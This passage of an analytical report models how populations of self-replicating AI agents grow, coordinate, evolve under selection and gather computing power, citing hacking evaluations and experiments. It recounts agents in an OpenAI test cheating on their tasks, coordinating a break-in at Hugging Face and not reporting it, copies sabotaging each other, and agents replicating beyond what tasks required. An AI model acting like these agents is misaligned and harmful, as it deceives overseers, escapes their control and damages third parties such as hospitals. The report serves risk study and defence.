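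Even success against good defences may reflect somebody else's skill. A person could give weak copies a method of attack that exploits an unreported flaw, and the copies would spread quickly until defenders fixed the flaw. If R then drops below one and stays there, the copies probably depended on that method. If R recovers because the copies have found new ways in, that is much stronger evidence of their capability.

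Tests of current models show why breaking in and staying in need separate measurements. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

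Twelve successes in a row suggest a true success rate of at least about 78%. If the attack had 50 equal steps, that would require about 99.5% reliability per step. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is therefore strong evidence of a high q on such networks, but almost no evidence about μ.

Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that breaking in and evasion don't have to improve together. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on evasion tasks, at 52% and 51%. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest category. If GPT-6 Astra kept R above one against active defenders, that would be evidence of capability beyond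 what its success at breaking in establishes.

A replicator is more likely to run an open-weight model than one it would have to steal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Either weakness could stop every copy at about the same point. If copies of such a model kept R above one on well-defended networks, investigators would be surprised and would have good reason to suspect a better model or outside help.

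A high R on defended networks shows skill at hacking and concealment, but not necessarily at persuading officials or designing a pathogen. A model's abilities can differ sharply even within computer security. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the small model alias2-mini captured none of the targets when it attacked a set of test networks, yet defended them as well as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

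An overall figure for R can hide the evidence that matters most. Suppose 99% of a population runs on television boxes with an R of 1.5, and the other 1% runs inside company networks with an R of 0.1. The average R is 1.49. If the copies in company networks learn to get past the defences and their R rises to 1.2, the average rises only to 1.50. Investigators would need a separate R for each kind of computer to notice that the population had acquired a dangerous new skill.

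## Coordination among copies

Investigators couldn't tell from R whether the copies work together, even with a separate R for each kind of computer. A thousand copies of the same model could have an R of 1.5 whether they follow one plan or act as separate thieves.

Copies in a group may not all contribute to it. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) describes tests of self-organising groups of 64 to 256 agents. Work quality was no better with 256 agents than with 64, and about 45% of the 256 stayed idle.

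### What copies need in order to act together

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they start with the same skills and habits, but they don't share memories. When one copy learns something, the others find out only if it sends them a message or leaves a note where they will look.

*MECoBench* (2026) measured how much communication helps pairs of agents in simulated physical environments. When the two agents could work in parallel, pairs running the model Gemma4-31B succeeded 83% of the time with messages and 72% without. When one agent had to hand something to the other, they succeeded 82% of the time with messages and 18% without. Cutting off communication would therefore do little to stop copies that send spam, but it could ruin a plan whose steps depend on one another.

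Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee that copies will share important information. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told models to maximise their group's revenue in a game where helping others cost nothing. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

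Copies also need to know which messages to trust. A defender could run the same open-weight model and pose as a member of the group. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model stayed about 85% accurate, while the accuracy of the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

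Too little trust also causes problems. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and split the decisive facts among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

Finally, copies need a way to divide up the work and settle conflicts, or they will attack the same target and undo one another's changes. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft that does this without a central manager. Each agent announces which part of the job it is taking and negotiates with any agent that has claimed the same part. It then does the work, tests it, resolves any clashes with other agents' changes and merges the result into a shared store. Copies on stolen machines would need something similar.

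### A population that shrinks when small and grows when large

If copies work independently, R is the same for ten copies as for ten thousand. Crawley and Tanaka's second model shows how collaboration could change this. In each interval, all N copies work on one shared attempt to add members, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new copies for every existing one, as might happen if the group found a way into a data centre that all its members could use. A fraction μ of the copies still disappears in each interval, so

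τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

R is now κp(N)/μ. It is above one when p(N) is greater than μ/κ, the break-even probability.

To work out how p(N) rises with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each extra level of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved, so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with depth. Each level also multiplies the work by a constant factor. If N copies do N times as much useful work as one, the depth they can reach therefore rises only with the logarithm of N. Putting these together gives

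1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success probability that testers measured with N₀ copies. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, which sets how quickly failures become rarer as the population grows. If we set p(N) equal to the break-even probability and solve for N, we get the critical size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the main example, a laboratory tests 16 copies and finds that 10% of their joint attempts succeed. The break-even probability is 20%, so R is 0.5 and the population dies out. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the population makes failure only about 2.4% less likely. But to break even, the failure rate has to fall just from 90% to 80%, a factor of 1.125. Since 1.125^(1/0.035) is about 29, a population 29 times as large, about 463 copies, would break even.

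| Copies | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.8 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 |

Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect. A population below a critical size dies out, although a larger one of the same animals would grow. The name comes from Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

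A single round of removals can achieve more against copies that collaborate than against independent ones. If defenders cut a population of independent copies from 600 to 400 and then stop, it resumes growing at the same percentage rate. In Crawley and Tanaka's example of collaborating copies, the same cut takes the population below its critical size, and it keeps shrinking.

Defenders could lower R without removing any copies. Suppose they split a population of 1,000 into ten groups of 100 that can't communicate. R falls from 1.1 to about 0.8 in every group, so all ten shrink.

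The model also makes small tests less reassuring. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI had published results on hacking-related tasks for groups of up to 16 agents, but had run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. They recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and re-estimate the critical size for each new AI model.

### How reliable the critical size is

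The critical size is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers it from 463 to about 86, and halving β raises it to about 13,400.

Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, they got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. With the rest of the example unchanged, those values give critical sizes from about 1,800 down to about 90. Each estimate rests on three data points, and the test didn't measure whether agents could set up further agents.

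The result also depends on how efficiently the copies share the work. Crawley and Tanaka tried three less favourable assumptions:

- If useful work rises more slowly than the number of copies (as N to the power 0.72), the critical size is about 1,714.
- If a shared bottleneck, such as a message channel, caps the total work, it is about 550. But if β is below about 0.026, no population can grow, however large it is.
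- If crowding makes very large groups less productive, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

All these versions assume unlimited resources and a constant loss rate, so κ and μ never change. But if the loss rate rises by a quarter, the break-even probability goes from 20% to 25% and the critical size from 463 to about 2,900.

Another problem is that the equation averages over many possible populations. Because all the copies share one attempt, good and bad luck don't even out among them. Suppose a success adds 50% to the population and 10% of copies disappear in every interval, so the break-even probability is 20%. A population that succeeds in exactly one interval out of five still ends up about 8% smaller, since 1.4 × 0.9⁴ is about 0.92. A few very lucky populations keep the average level while most shrink. In this example, a typical population would need about 1,900 copies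 to hold its size.

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a "toy theory" and say it isn't meant to make precise predictions. They show that a critical size could exist under reasonable assumptions, but we don't know whether any current population is near one.

The model describes growth and has no term for harm, but the two are linked. Copies that get better at breaking into computers by working together could use the same skill against a hospital. Investigators could look for such improvement by tracking the replication rate, R, which should fall as the pool of vulnerable computers shrinks. If R rises instead, the copies may be collaborating or learning, and investigators should find out what else they can now do.

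### What larger groups achieve

Zhan and colleagues tested how the size of a group of agents affects its performance. They gave groups six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access, and measured the share of each program's tests that the new version passed. On the five hardest programs, the average rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128.

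They ran 1,024 agents on only one of the programs, the document converter pandoc. The pass rate was 33.9% with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024, so about a thousand times as many agents achieved about 1.6 times the score. If we use the share of failed tests as the chance of failure in the p(N) formula, β is about 0.026 for the five programs and 0.056 for pandoc. These values are in the same range as those from OpenAI's hacking test, but rebuilding a program is a very different task from replicating.

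Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while a single agent was still below that level after two hours. Speed could matter more to an attacker than the final score, because defenders would have less time to respond.

AI agents sometimes do worse in a team than alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents that had the same amount of computing power. The best team did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. At a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every type of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Searching thousands of networks for vulnerable machines is more like the financial analysis, while a long attack on one well-defended network may be closer to the planning task. If so, collaboration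 would help copies more with spreading than with some of the most dangerous attacks.

Kim and colleagues also found that errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, and about fourfold when a central coordinator checked them. A population of copies could use a coordinator to limit errors, but defenders could then disrupt the whole group by removing the coordinator.

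In a comparison closer to hacking, Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and separately assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing, and roughly half the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents weren't searching. Within the same code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per unit of computing. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so an attacker would find more by using both methods.

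These experiments kept the number of agents fixed during each run, so they didn't measure R. They show how a group's abilities may change with its size, and those abilities affect both how fast a population could spread and how much harm it could do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents carried out a real attack that their operators had not planned. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many were given tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. While looking for ways to cheat, some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

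For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test would score them. They broke into the company's systems and gained access to private databases.

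The agents developed much of what a group needs to act together. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had worked on a task traceable to it. Others introduced "hold" and "veto" messages to stop agents from interfering with shared equipment. After one agent accidentally posed as another, at least 19 began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message.

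Some agents accepted almost certain failure at their own tasks to run experiments that might help the rest. None reported the attack. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A conspiracy of 1,200 people would be unlikely to keep its secret so well.

Coordination sometimes broke down. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Wijk and colleagues warn that they relied on AI to analyse most of the records, and that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They still conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

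The incident is strong evidence that coordinated agents can do harm, but weak evidence about how their numbers grow. Under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, a population can grow by recruiting existing systems, so the group grew from one member to about 1,200 in five days. But OpenAI had launched all of these agents, so the group could recruit only from those already running. When many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at once on 12 July, activity fell sharply. The damage to Hugging Face didn't depend on the agents' ability to replace those they lost.

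Counting the running agents would also have revealed little, since only a small share of the tens of thousands took part. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that joined were therefore probably more willing to break rules than the average agent. Anderson adds that OpenAI thinks training its agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to one another. Copies of a model without that training might cooperate less readily.

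### When copies get in one another's way

Identical copies can also work against each other. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others were there. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock one another's accounts and run scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some disguised their own malicious code as another copy's.

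Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some, one copy had first locked out the others. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. Sharing weights did not give the copies a common purpose, because their instructions differed. Copies released by different criminals might fight in the same way.

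Fights like these could slow a population's growth. Take the slower replicator from earlier in the report, which adds 15% to its numbers in each interval and loses 10%. If its copies destroyed another 6% of their own population per interval, R would fall from 1.5 to about 0.94. The copies wouldn't necessarily do less harm, however. If three of them fought over a hospital's server, the hospital could lose the use of it whichever copy won.

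Copies that fail to coordinate can do damage without being hostile. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Agents that share a goal and cooperate willingly can still neglect something that each would have handled alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, although they could not do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

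With Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Stronger models did not always have larger gaps. In a task to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

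Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, the same explanation held clearly for only one model.

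The experiment provides no evidence about R, since the team never tried to add members. It shows that a group can cause more harm than one of its members would alone, even when nobody intends any. A safety test on a single copy could therefore miss the danger from a team of well-meaning copies. For a population that intends harm, diffusion of responsibility might be a weakness, because an attack could fail if every copy assumed another had checked a crucial step, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test teams that intended harm.

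In one set of experiments, the most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down what safety required. A harmful population could likewise make one copy responsible for the success of an attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already begun assigning owners to their projects without any person telling them to.

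## Goals, and how selection may change them

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how a test would score them. A criminal gang could have carried out the same break-in to sell the company's data. Two populations with these different aims could have the same R.

### Four aims that fit the same R

Imagine four populations of 10,000 copies each. All run the same model on the same kinds of stolen machines, and each population has an R of 1.5.

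Copies in the first population do nothing except make more copies. The harm comes from the computing power they use. If each copy uses $2 worth a day, the population costs its victims $20,000 a day, plus the cost of removing it.

The second population serves a criminal. If each copy also steals $100 a day through scams, the damage rises to about $1 million a day. The criminal could give the copies a new task at any time, or sell control of them to someone who wants to cause a blackout.

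The third population is working on an ordinary task but has exceeded the limits its owner intended. A company might ask an agent to test its software, and the agent might take over outside computers to finish sooner. The harm depends on which computers it takes. If they belong to a hospital, patients could suffer even though the task had nothing to do with them.

The fourth population seeks power over people and institutions. It might steal nothing for years, because theft would expose it, and an investigator who judged the four populations by the damage so far would rank it as the safest. But if it has a one in 1,000 chance of eventually causing a disaster that kills a million people, its expected death toll is 1,000.

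These invented figures are all compatible with the same R, because κ, q and μ describe only how well copies spread and survive. Aims can still affect those quantities, since a copy that spends its day on scams has less time to replicate and is more likely to attract attention. The last three populations also copy themselves only as a means to something else, so they might stop once they had enough copies.

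In the main laboratory studies, people told the models to replicate, so those studies provide little evidence about which aim a real population would have. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) came closer to testing this. It gave more than 20 AI agents realistic tasks and measured how often and how far they replicated beyond what the tasks needed. It found that the risk of uncontrolled replication was widespread when agents worked under realistic pressures. This is evidence for the third kind of aim. An agent that starts ten copies when three would do is bad at respecting limits, but it may not be trying to survive or control anyone.

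### How a variant takes over

A population that starts with a harmless aim may not keep it. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, sets out the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, their offspring must inherit the differences, and the differences must affect survival and reproduction. AI copies could meet all three. One copy might have instructions to look for neglected servers, its successors might receive the same instructions, and they might last longer as a result.

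Suppose 1% of the copies in a population have an inherited trait that gives them an R of 1.5, while the rest have an R of 1.2. The ratio of copies with the trait to copies without it grows by a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so after t generations it is 1.25ᵗ/99. The table shows the results for a population that starts with 1,000 copies.

| Generation | Share with the variant | Average R | Total copies |
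|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.20 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.23 | 6,700 |
| 20 | 47% | 1.34 | 71,000 |
| 30 | 89% | 1.47 | 2.2 million |

The average R rises although no individual copy gets better at spreading. A safety test can go out of date in the same way. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows this with a population of agents that have permission to copy themselves. Nine-tenths of the agents produce an unauthorised copy at 1% of their opportunities and the other tenth at 51%, so the average is 6%, below a limit of 11%. If the riskier agents leave twice as many descendants, their share rises from 10% to 18% in one generation and 31% in two. The average risk is then 16%, which is over the limit, although no agent's behaviour has changed since the test.

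A variant with a higher R doesn't always win, because selection also depends on speed. If a variant has R = 1.5 but takes three times as long per generation as the ordinary copies, which have R = 1.2, the ordinary copies grow by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.73, while the variant grows by a factor of 1.5. Over 30 generations of the ordinary copies, the variant's share falls from 1% to about 0.25%. Many useful variants would also disappear before selection could favour them. A new variant usually starts as a single copy, and at R = 1.5 about two in three such lines die out by chance.

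### What copies can inherit

Selection can change a population only if its members differ. An AI system that replicates by copying its weight file produces exact copies, so a population that inherits only its weights can't evolve.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore tried other ways for a model to reproduce. In one, a tiny language model of about 1.2 million parameters wrote out a program that trained its successor, and any writing mistakes were mutations. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 couldn't reproduce, because nearly any random change to the program broke it. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, to the program. A mistake in a comment did no damage, and the model that carried it passed it to all 20 of its children.

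Harmful mutations are so common that selection tends to favour accurate copying. In another of Hintze's experiments, models copied their own weights and deliberately altered them. Some populations broke down, and others switched their mutations off and stopped evolving. Large models could in principle avoid exact copying by training their successors, but Hintze concludes that this is too expensive for now and would lose much of what the parent has learned.

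However, copies can inherit more than weights. The small models in Anthropic's study improved by leaving notes for their successors. An agent's instructions can also change while its model stays the same, and this may be the easier way for agents to evolve.

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents that became popular in early 2026, is a good example. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in their text files, which total about 50 kilobytes and describe each agent's personality and aims. The reasoning comes from a separate language model, which the agent can use over the internet. To replicate, the agent has to send its text files to another server, install the free software there and start it. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade experiment is more than two million times the size of those files.

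Some researchers call agents that spread in this way personality self-replicators. They could evolve more easily than Hintze's models because changing a sentence in a text file rarely stops an agent from working. Two agents could also combine parts of their files. The most likely harms are scams, spam and stolen computing power, much as with ordinary computer viruses. Selection could make such agents better at surviving, but only within the limits of the model that does their reasoning. If they all get that model from one company, the company could stop them by blocking their requests, unless they can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model.

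Selection can change behaviour quickly even when agents inherit only text. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that all used the same Claude model and differed only in their instructions. In each round, every agent answered an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency. In one version of the market, agents paid one unit for every token they wrote, but there was no penalty for a wrong answer. The researchers' program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were a reworded version of a successful agent's.

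After 25 rounds, the average answer had shrunk from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. Some of the later instructions told agents to give no reasoning at all. In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy ended at 67%, so the rewording alone doesn't explain the drop in the first market.

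Nobody told the agents the rules or how well they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have planned these changes. The first market didn't reward wrong answers, but accuracy fell because it penalized writing, and these agents needed to write out their working to get the sums right. Selection can therefore change a trait that doesn't affect survival if it is tied to one that does. The experiment used a single model and a program that did all the copying, so it doesn't show how fast replicators would evolve on real networks.

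### When selection favours harm

Selection favours whatever helps copies spread. Harm becomes more common if it helps them spread, or if it comes with something else that does.

A variant might demand ransoms and spend the money on rented servers. If this raises its R from 1.2 to 1.5, it takes over, as in the table. But ransom demands also bring in the police. If the resulting losses outweigh the gain from the extra servers and its R falls to 1.1 instead, the variant's share drops from 1% to less than 0.1% in 30 generations. The Witty worm had a similar problem, since it destroyed the machines it needed to spread.

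In many places, a copy may survive best by doing nothing that anyone notices. Selection would then make the population less harmful from day to day. It would also make the copies harder to find, which would matter a great deal if their aims later changed or a criminal gained control of them.

Selection could also make copies more capable of harm without making them more inclined to cause it. If copies spread by breaking into company networks, selection would favor those that were better at it, and the same skill would help them get into a power station's control system. The population could then become capable of causing a blackout even if no copy benefited from causing one.

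### Bred and feral AI

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that the effect of selection depends on who controls reproduction. When people decide which AI systems to keep and copy, they are breeding them, as they breed dogs or wheat, and companies generally breed AI to be helpful and obedient. He would expect evolution to produce selfishness or a drive to dominate only if AI went feral, meaning that it reproduced without human supervision.

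Boudry and Friederich developed this distinction in reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AI over humans. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies already meets Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich answer that when people choose products in a market, their choices are still a form of breeding. But in *The Selfish Machine* they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could pose a grave danger to human societies if they went feral and competed without supervision.

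The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in April 2026, but they find it less reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they worry that farmers bred animals for traits that had no effect on human control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which may weaken that control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. His reply is a fair answer to the idea that intelligence always brings a desire to escape, but it is less convincing for agents that can use the internet and start other agents, because a chess program can only play chess.

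In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves, which could let them evolve outside human control. The point about ability is reasonable, but Palisade's agents were following instructions, so their success doesn't show that bred AI is starting to escape human control on its own.

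The two sides also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues compare the way people copy and alter them to an ecosystem, because no one is in charge. Boudry compares it to dog breeding, in which thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes. If criminals select AI for its ability to deceive, he says, the resulting harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution. He is probably right about the cause, but the victims would be no better off. In a bred population, unlike a feral one, people set the aims, but some of those people want to do harm.

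Bred AI can also sustain a feral population. Cadotte shows that unauthorised copies can increase in number even if each makes fewer than one successor on average, as long as an authorised population keeps producing new ones. Suppose that, in each generation, the authorised population grows by 10% and produces one unauthorised copy for every hundred members, and that the unauthorised copies have an R of 0.5. They settle at about 1.7% of the authorised population and then grow with it at 10% per generation. Removing them faster would reduce that share but wouldn't stop the growth.

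Two kinds of feral copy could also keep each other alive, for example if one stole passwords and the other found computing power. Cadotte simulated two groups of 256 agents. Alone, each group shrank by about a quarter per generation and averaged about 8 agents after 12 generations. When the groups could help each other, both grew in all 32 runs, to an average of about 5,000 agents each. Testing either group alone would have suggested that it was dying out.

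### Whether a nuisance would become dangerous

The strongest argument for expecting a nuisance to get worse is that attempts to remove it select for the copies hardest to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose 1% of a population of 100,000 copies is unusually hard to detect. Defenders introduce a tool that cuts the R of ordinary copies to 0.6, but the hard-to-detect copies keep an R of 1.1. After ten generations the population has fallen to about 3,200, but about four fifths of those copies are the hard-to-detect kind, so the population starts to grow again. The defenders might think at this point that they have nearly won. The population takes nearly 40 more generations to return to its original size, so they have time to find a better tool if they realise what is happening.

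Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, but he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. People who write computer viruses and security companies have fought for decades without either side winning for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that viruses often become less lethal over time. People would also have well-behaved AI to help them hunt feral AI. He thinks evolving AI would threaten human survival only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond.

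The record of computer viruses is good evidence that evasion alone doesn't lead to disaster. The comparison with parasites is weaker. A disease can kill tens of millions of people without wiping out its hosts, and that would still be a catastrophe. An AI copy's host is also a computer rather than a person, so selection would work against copies that destroy computers or cut off their electricity. Selection would protect people only to the extent that the copies depended on them.

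Another disagreement is about how long dangerous goals would take to evolve. Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation or dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to appear, unless someone programs it in. At three days per generation, a thousand generations would take about eight years. An agent made of small text files could perhaps copy itself every hour, and a thousand generations would then take six weeks. The changes also might not be blind. Hintze's random mutations nearly always broke the program, but Pilgrim and colleagues used a language model to reword the instructions, and behaviour changed greatly within 25 rounds. However, the behaviour that evolved in their experiment was a habit of answering briefly, which is a much simpler change than a new ambition to control people.

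Feral models trained to follow instructions and ask for help might also do badly alone at first. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that escaped from domestication, notes that breeding can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet many have established themselves there. If a population of feral models survived that stage, selection would have more time to act on it.

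Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution until someone makes it measurable. Investigators could start by capturing copies from several generations and comparing their instructions and notes. If a passage about avoiding security software appeared in 5% of copies one month and 40% the next, it was probably helping them spread or was inherited along with something else that did. Investigators might see such a change well before it had much effect on R.

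## Resources the copies control

Investigators may learn from captured instructions what a population of copies is trying to do. To judge whether it could succeed, they also need to know what resources it controls, such as computing power, money, passwords and positions inside important networks, none of which can be reliably estimated from the number of copies.

### Counting work instead of copies

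For many purposes a better measure is effective labour, the useful work that a population does per day. In its simplest form,

effective labour = copies × speed × skill,

where speed is the number of tasks a copy attempts per day and skill is the share it completes successfully. A thousand copies that each attempt 10 tasks a day and complete half of them finish 5,000 tasks. A hundred copies that attempt 100 each and complete 90% finish 9,000. The formula applies to one kind of task at a time.

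The speed of each copy depends on its hardware. Suppose a chip produces 100 tokens per second for one copy. If that copy starts a second one on the same chip and each runs at 50 tokens per second, the population has doubled but its effective labour hasn't changed. On a real chip, total output rises at first as copies are added, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory and can use each fetched weight for several copies at once. Once the chip is fully busy, every new copy slows down the others.

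Crawley and Tanaka also distinguish the number of copies from the effective work they produce. In their main model, work rises in proportion to the number of copies. They mention that it could rise with the square of that number if copies reuse one another's discoveries, so that ten times as many copies would do a hundred times as much work. Both versions assume that the average computing budget per copy stays the same as copies are added, which isn't true of a replicator that runs more copies on the machines it already has.

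### A million household devices

Suppose a replicator takes over a million household devices and needs 15 of them to run one model, as in Anthropic's test with television boxes. It can then run about 67,000 copies. If each copy produces one token per second, together they produce 67,000 tokens per second. If a data-centre server produces 10,000 tokens per second, about seven servers would match their output.

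The measured speed on the television boxes was lower, at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, the 67,000 copies together produce about 26,000 tokens per second, less than the output of three such servers.

Anthropic made a similar comparison using a real botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android television boxes. Anthropic estimates that a network that size has about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about five servers with the common eight chips each. This result is close to that of the first calculation partly by luck, since the 10,000 tokens per second were an assumption. But at Anthropic's ratio, a replicator gains as much computing power from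 hacking one such server as from hacking 400,000 household devices. Zhou and Freeman accordingly call data-centre chips a clear, high-value target for this kind of malware.

A server is also more useful than an equal amount of computing power spread over slow devices. At 0.39 tokens per second, a copy needs six days to finish a job that takes 200,000 tokens. On a server, at 50 tokens per second, it finishes in a little over an hour, before most defenders would have noticed anything.

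Outside the laboratory, the household copies would probably do worse. Few homes have 15 suitable devices, so a replicator would have to split one model among several homes. Each token has to pass through all the pieces, so if every hop over the internet adds 0.05 seconds, the speed drops from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens per second. Copies would also lose pieces when devices go offline. If 1% of devices do so each day, about 14% of copies lose at least one of their 15 pieces that day.

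The replicator could avoid these problems by running a model small enough for one device. It would then have a million copies instead of 67,000, but each would be much less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a model with one billion parameters on a cheap computer with 4 GB of memory, the same amount as each of the television boxes. Given a list of three household devices it could control, the model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

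Nolan reports that some of the largest models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. If memory needs grow in proportion to the model's size, one copy of such a model would take about 2,900 television boxes, and a million boxes would hold about 350 copies. The same million boxes could therefore host a million copies, 67,000 or 350, depending on the model. An expert quoted by Live Science doubts that anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could feasibly replicate at present, because it needs so much hardware.

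Household devices are a poor source of computing power today, but that may change as their hardware improves. *Cascadia* (2026) describes running a 975-billion-parameter model on eleven AI PCs, which are personal computers with chips designed for AI. That model is about 37 times as large as the one on the television boxes and needs fewer machines. A million such computers could hold about 91,000 copies of it. However, they are probably better secured than a $55 television box, and each copy would run more slowly if its pieces were in different homes. Air and colleagues expect each generation of models to bring replication closer to cheap, accessible hardware, where containing it becomes much harder.

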